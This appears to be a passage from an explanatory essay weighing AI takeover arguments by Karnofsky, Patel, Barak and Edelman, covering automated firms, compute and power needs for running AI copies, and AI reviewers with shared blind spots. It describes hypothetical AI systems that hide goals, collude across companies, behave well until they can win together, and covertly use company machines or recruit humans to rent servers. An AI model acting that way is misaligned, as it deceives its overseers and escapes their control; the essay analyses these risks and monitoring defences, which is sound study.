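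Edelman, who answers critics on LessWrong as benedelman, concedes that the essay's evidence from chief executives' test scores may be its weakest point. But he adds that even if greater intelligence would make chief executives more effective, human executives might get all of that benefit from AI tools.

Chess suggests that people working with AI may not keep their advantage over AI working alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would no longer contribute anything. Business differs from chess, but a human chief executive could also become superfluous or be too slow.

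Suppose a project has 100 stages, each of which takes AI workers ten minutes. An all-AI firm finishes in about 17 hours. A firm where a human spends an hour approving each stage needs about 117 hours, or about 27 if the human approves only every tenth stage. The human-led firm can nearly keep up, but only by letting AI make most of the decisions. One commenter asks how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into "AI with a human peripheral".

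Another commenter thinks people would still prefer to deal with the human-led firm because they trust it more. That trust could help a lot when the firm needs a loan, a licence or a government contract, but it would matter less to customers who just want the cheapest product.

The comparison also assumes that the human-led firm's AI works in the firm's interest. Karnofsky expects a balance of power between many companies' systems to fail if the systems share goals that differ from ours and cooperate. Edelman asks whether AI defenders would have the long-term goals that would lead them to cooperate with an attacker. Neither can settle this by argument. Barak reports little collusion, but in models less capable than the ones Karnofsky has in mind.

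### Automated firms

Patel expects automated firms to out-compete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without a secret plan or any single AI outwitting the world. A firm whose workers are copies of an AI can sell at lower prices, reinvest its profits in more computing and grow, as successful firms always have. It could have a million good engineers, as Britain had many like Trevithick, and none of them would need to be powerful.

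Patel and Karnofsky both expect vast numbers of capable workers to matter more than one genius, but they differ on whose side the workers would be on. The firms in Patel's forecast compete with each other and start with human owners, so their success would at first make those owners powerful rather than the AI.

Competition between firms would protect people less if most of them rented copies of the same few models. A thousand companies might look independent while three developers' models made most of their decisions. If one of those models had a hidden goal, copies of it would already be working in hundreds of rival companies, with authority over money and staff.

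### What an AI would depend on

Every copy of an AI needs a computer, and at present people own those computers. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on fluids because OpenAI told them to, and they had no legal right to use its machines for anything else.

Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or pretend to do ordinary work while using a company's machines for their own purposes. This would be much easier for a small group than a large one. The table uses his figure for running a copy, and assumes chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and draw 700 watts.

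| Copies running at once | Chips | Electricity, without cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 300 million | 30 million | 21 gigawatts |

A hundred rented chips would attract no attention, but thirty million would need about as much power as 20 large nuclear reactors produce and would be impossible to hide. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AI population can operate openly because companies build the data centres and profit from running them. The systems behave well until they have a good chance of winning together. People could switch them off before then, but doing so would become very expensive as businesses came to rely on them.

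An AI is also far easier to inspect than a human conspirator. A developer can run trials to see what a copy of a model does with absolute power, which Stalin's colleagues couldn't do with him. The developer can also read the model's messages and retrain it if it misbehaves. But one person reading at normal speed would need more than 3,000 working years to finish what the agents wrote for the Navier–Stokes proof, so in practice other AI systems have to do most of the reading.

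Using a copy of the same model as a reviewer would be risky, because copies share weaknesses. If one reviewer misses 10% of errors, adding a second who also misses 10% but has unrelated blind spots cuts the total missed to 1%. An identical copy may miss the same 10%. The two AI systems running the *Wall Street Journal*'s office shop both accepted the same forged minutes as real.

The same weakness would endanger an AI trying to seize power. Cortés's soldiers disagreed with him and each other, so a trick that fooled one might not have fooled the next. An army of identical copies could all fall for the same trick at once, and an opponent with a copy of the model could practise the trick in private until it worked.
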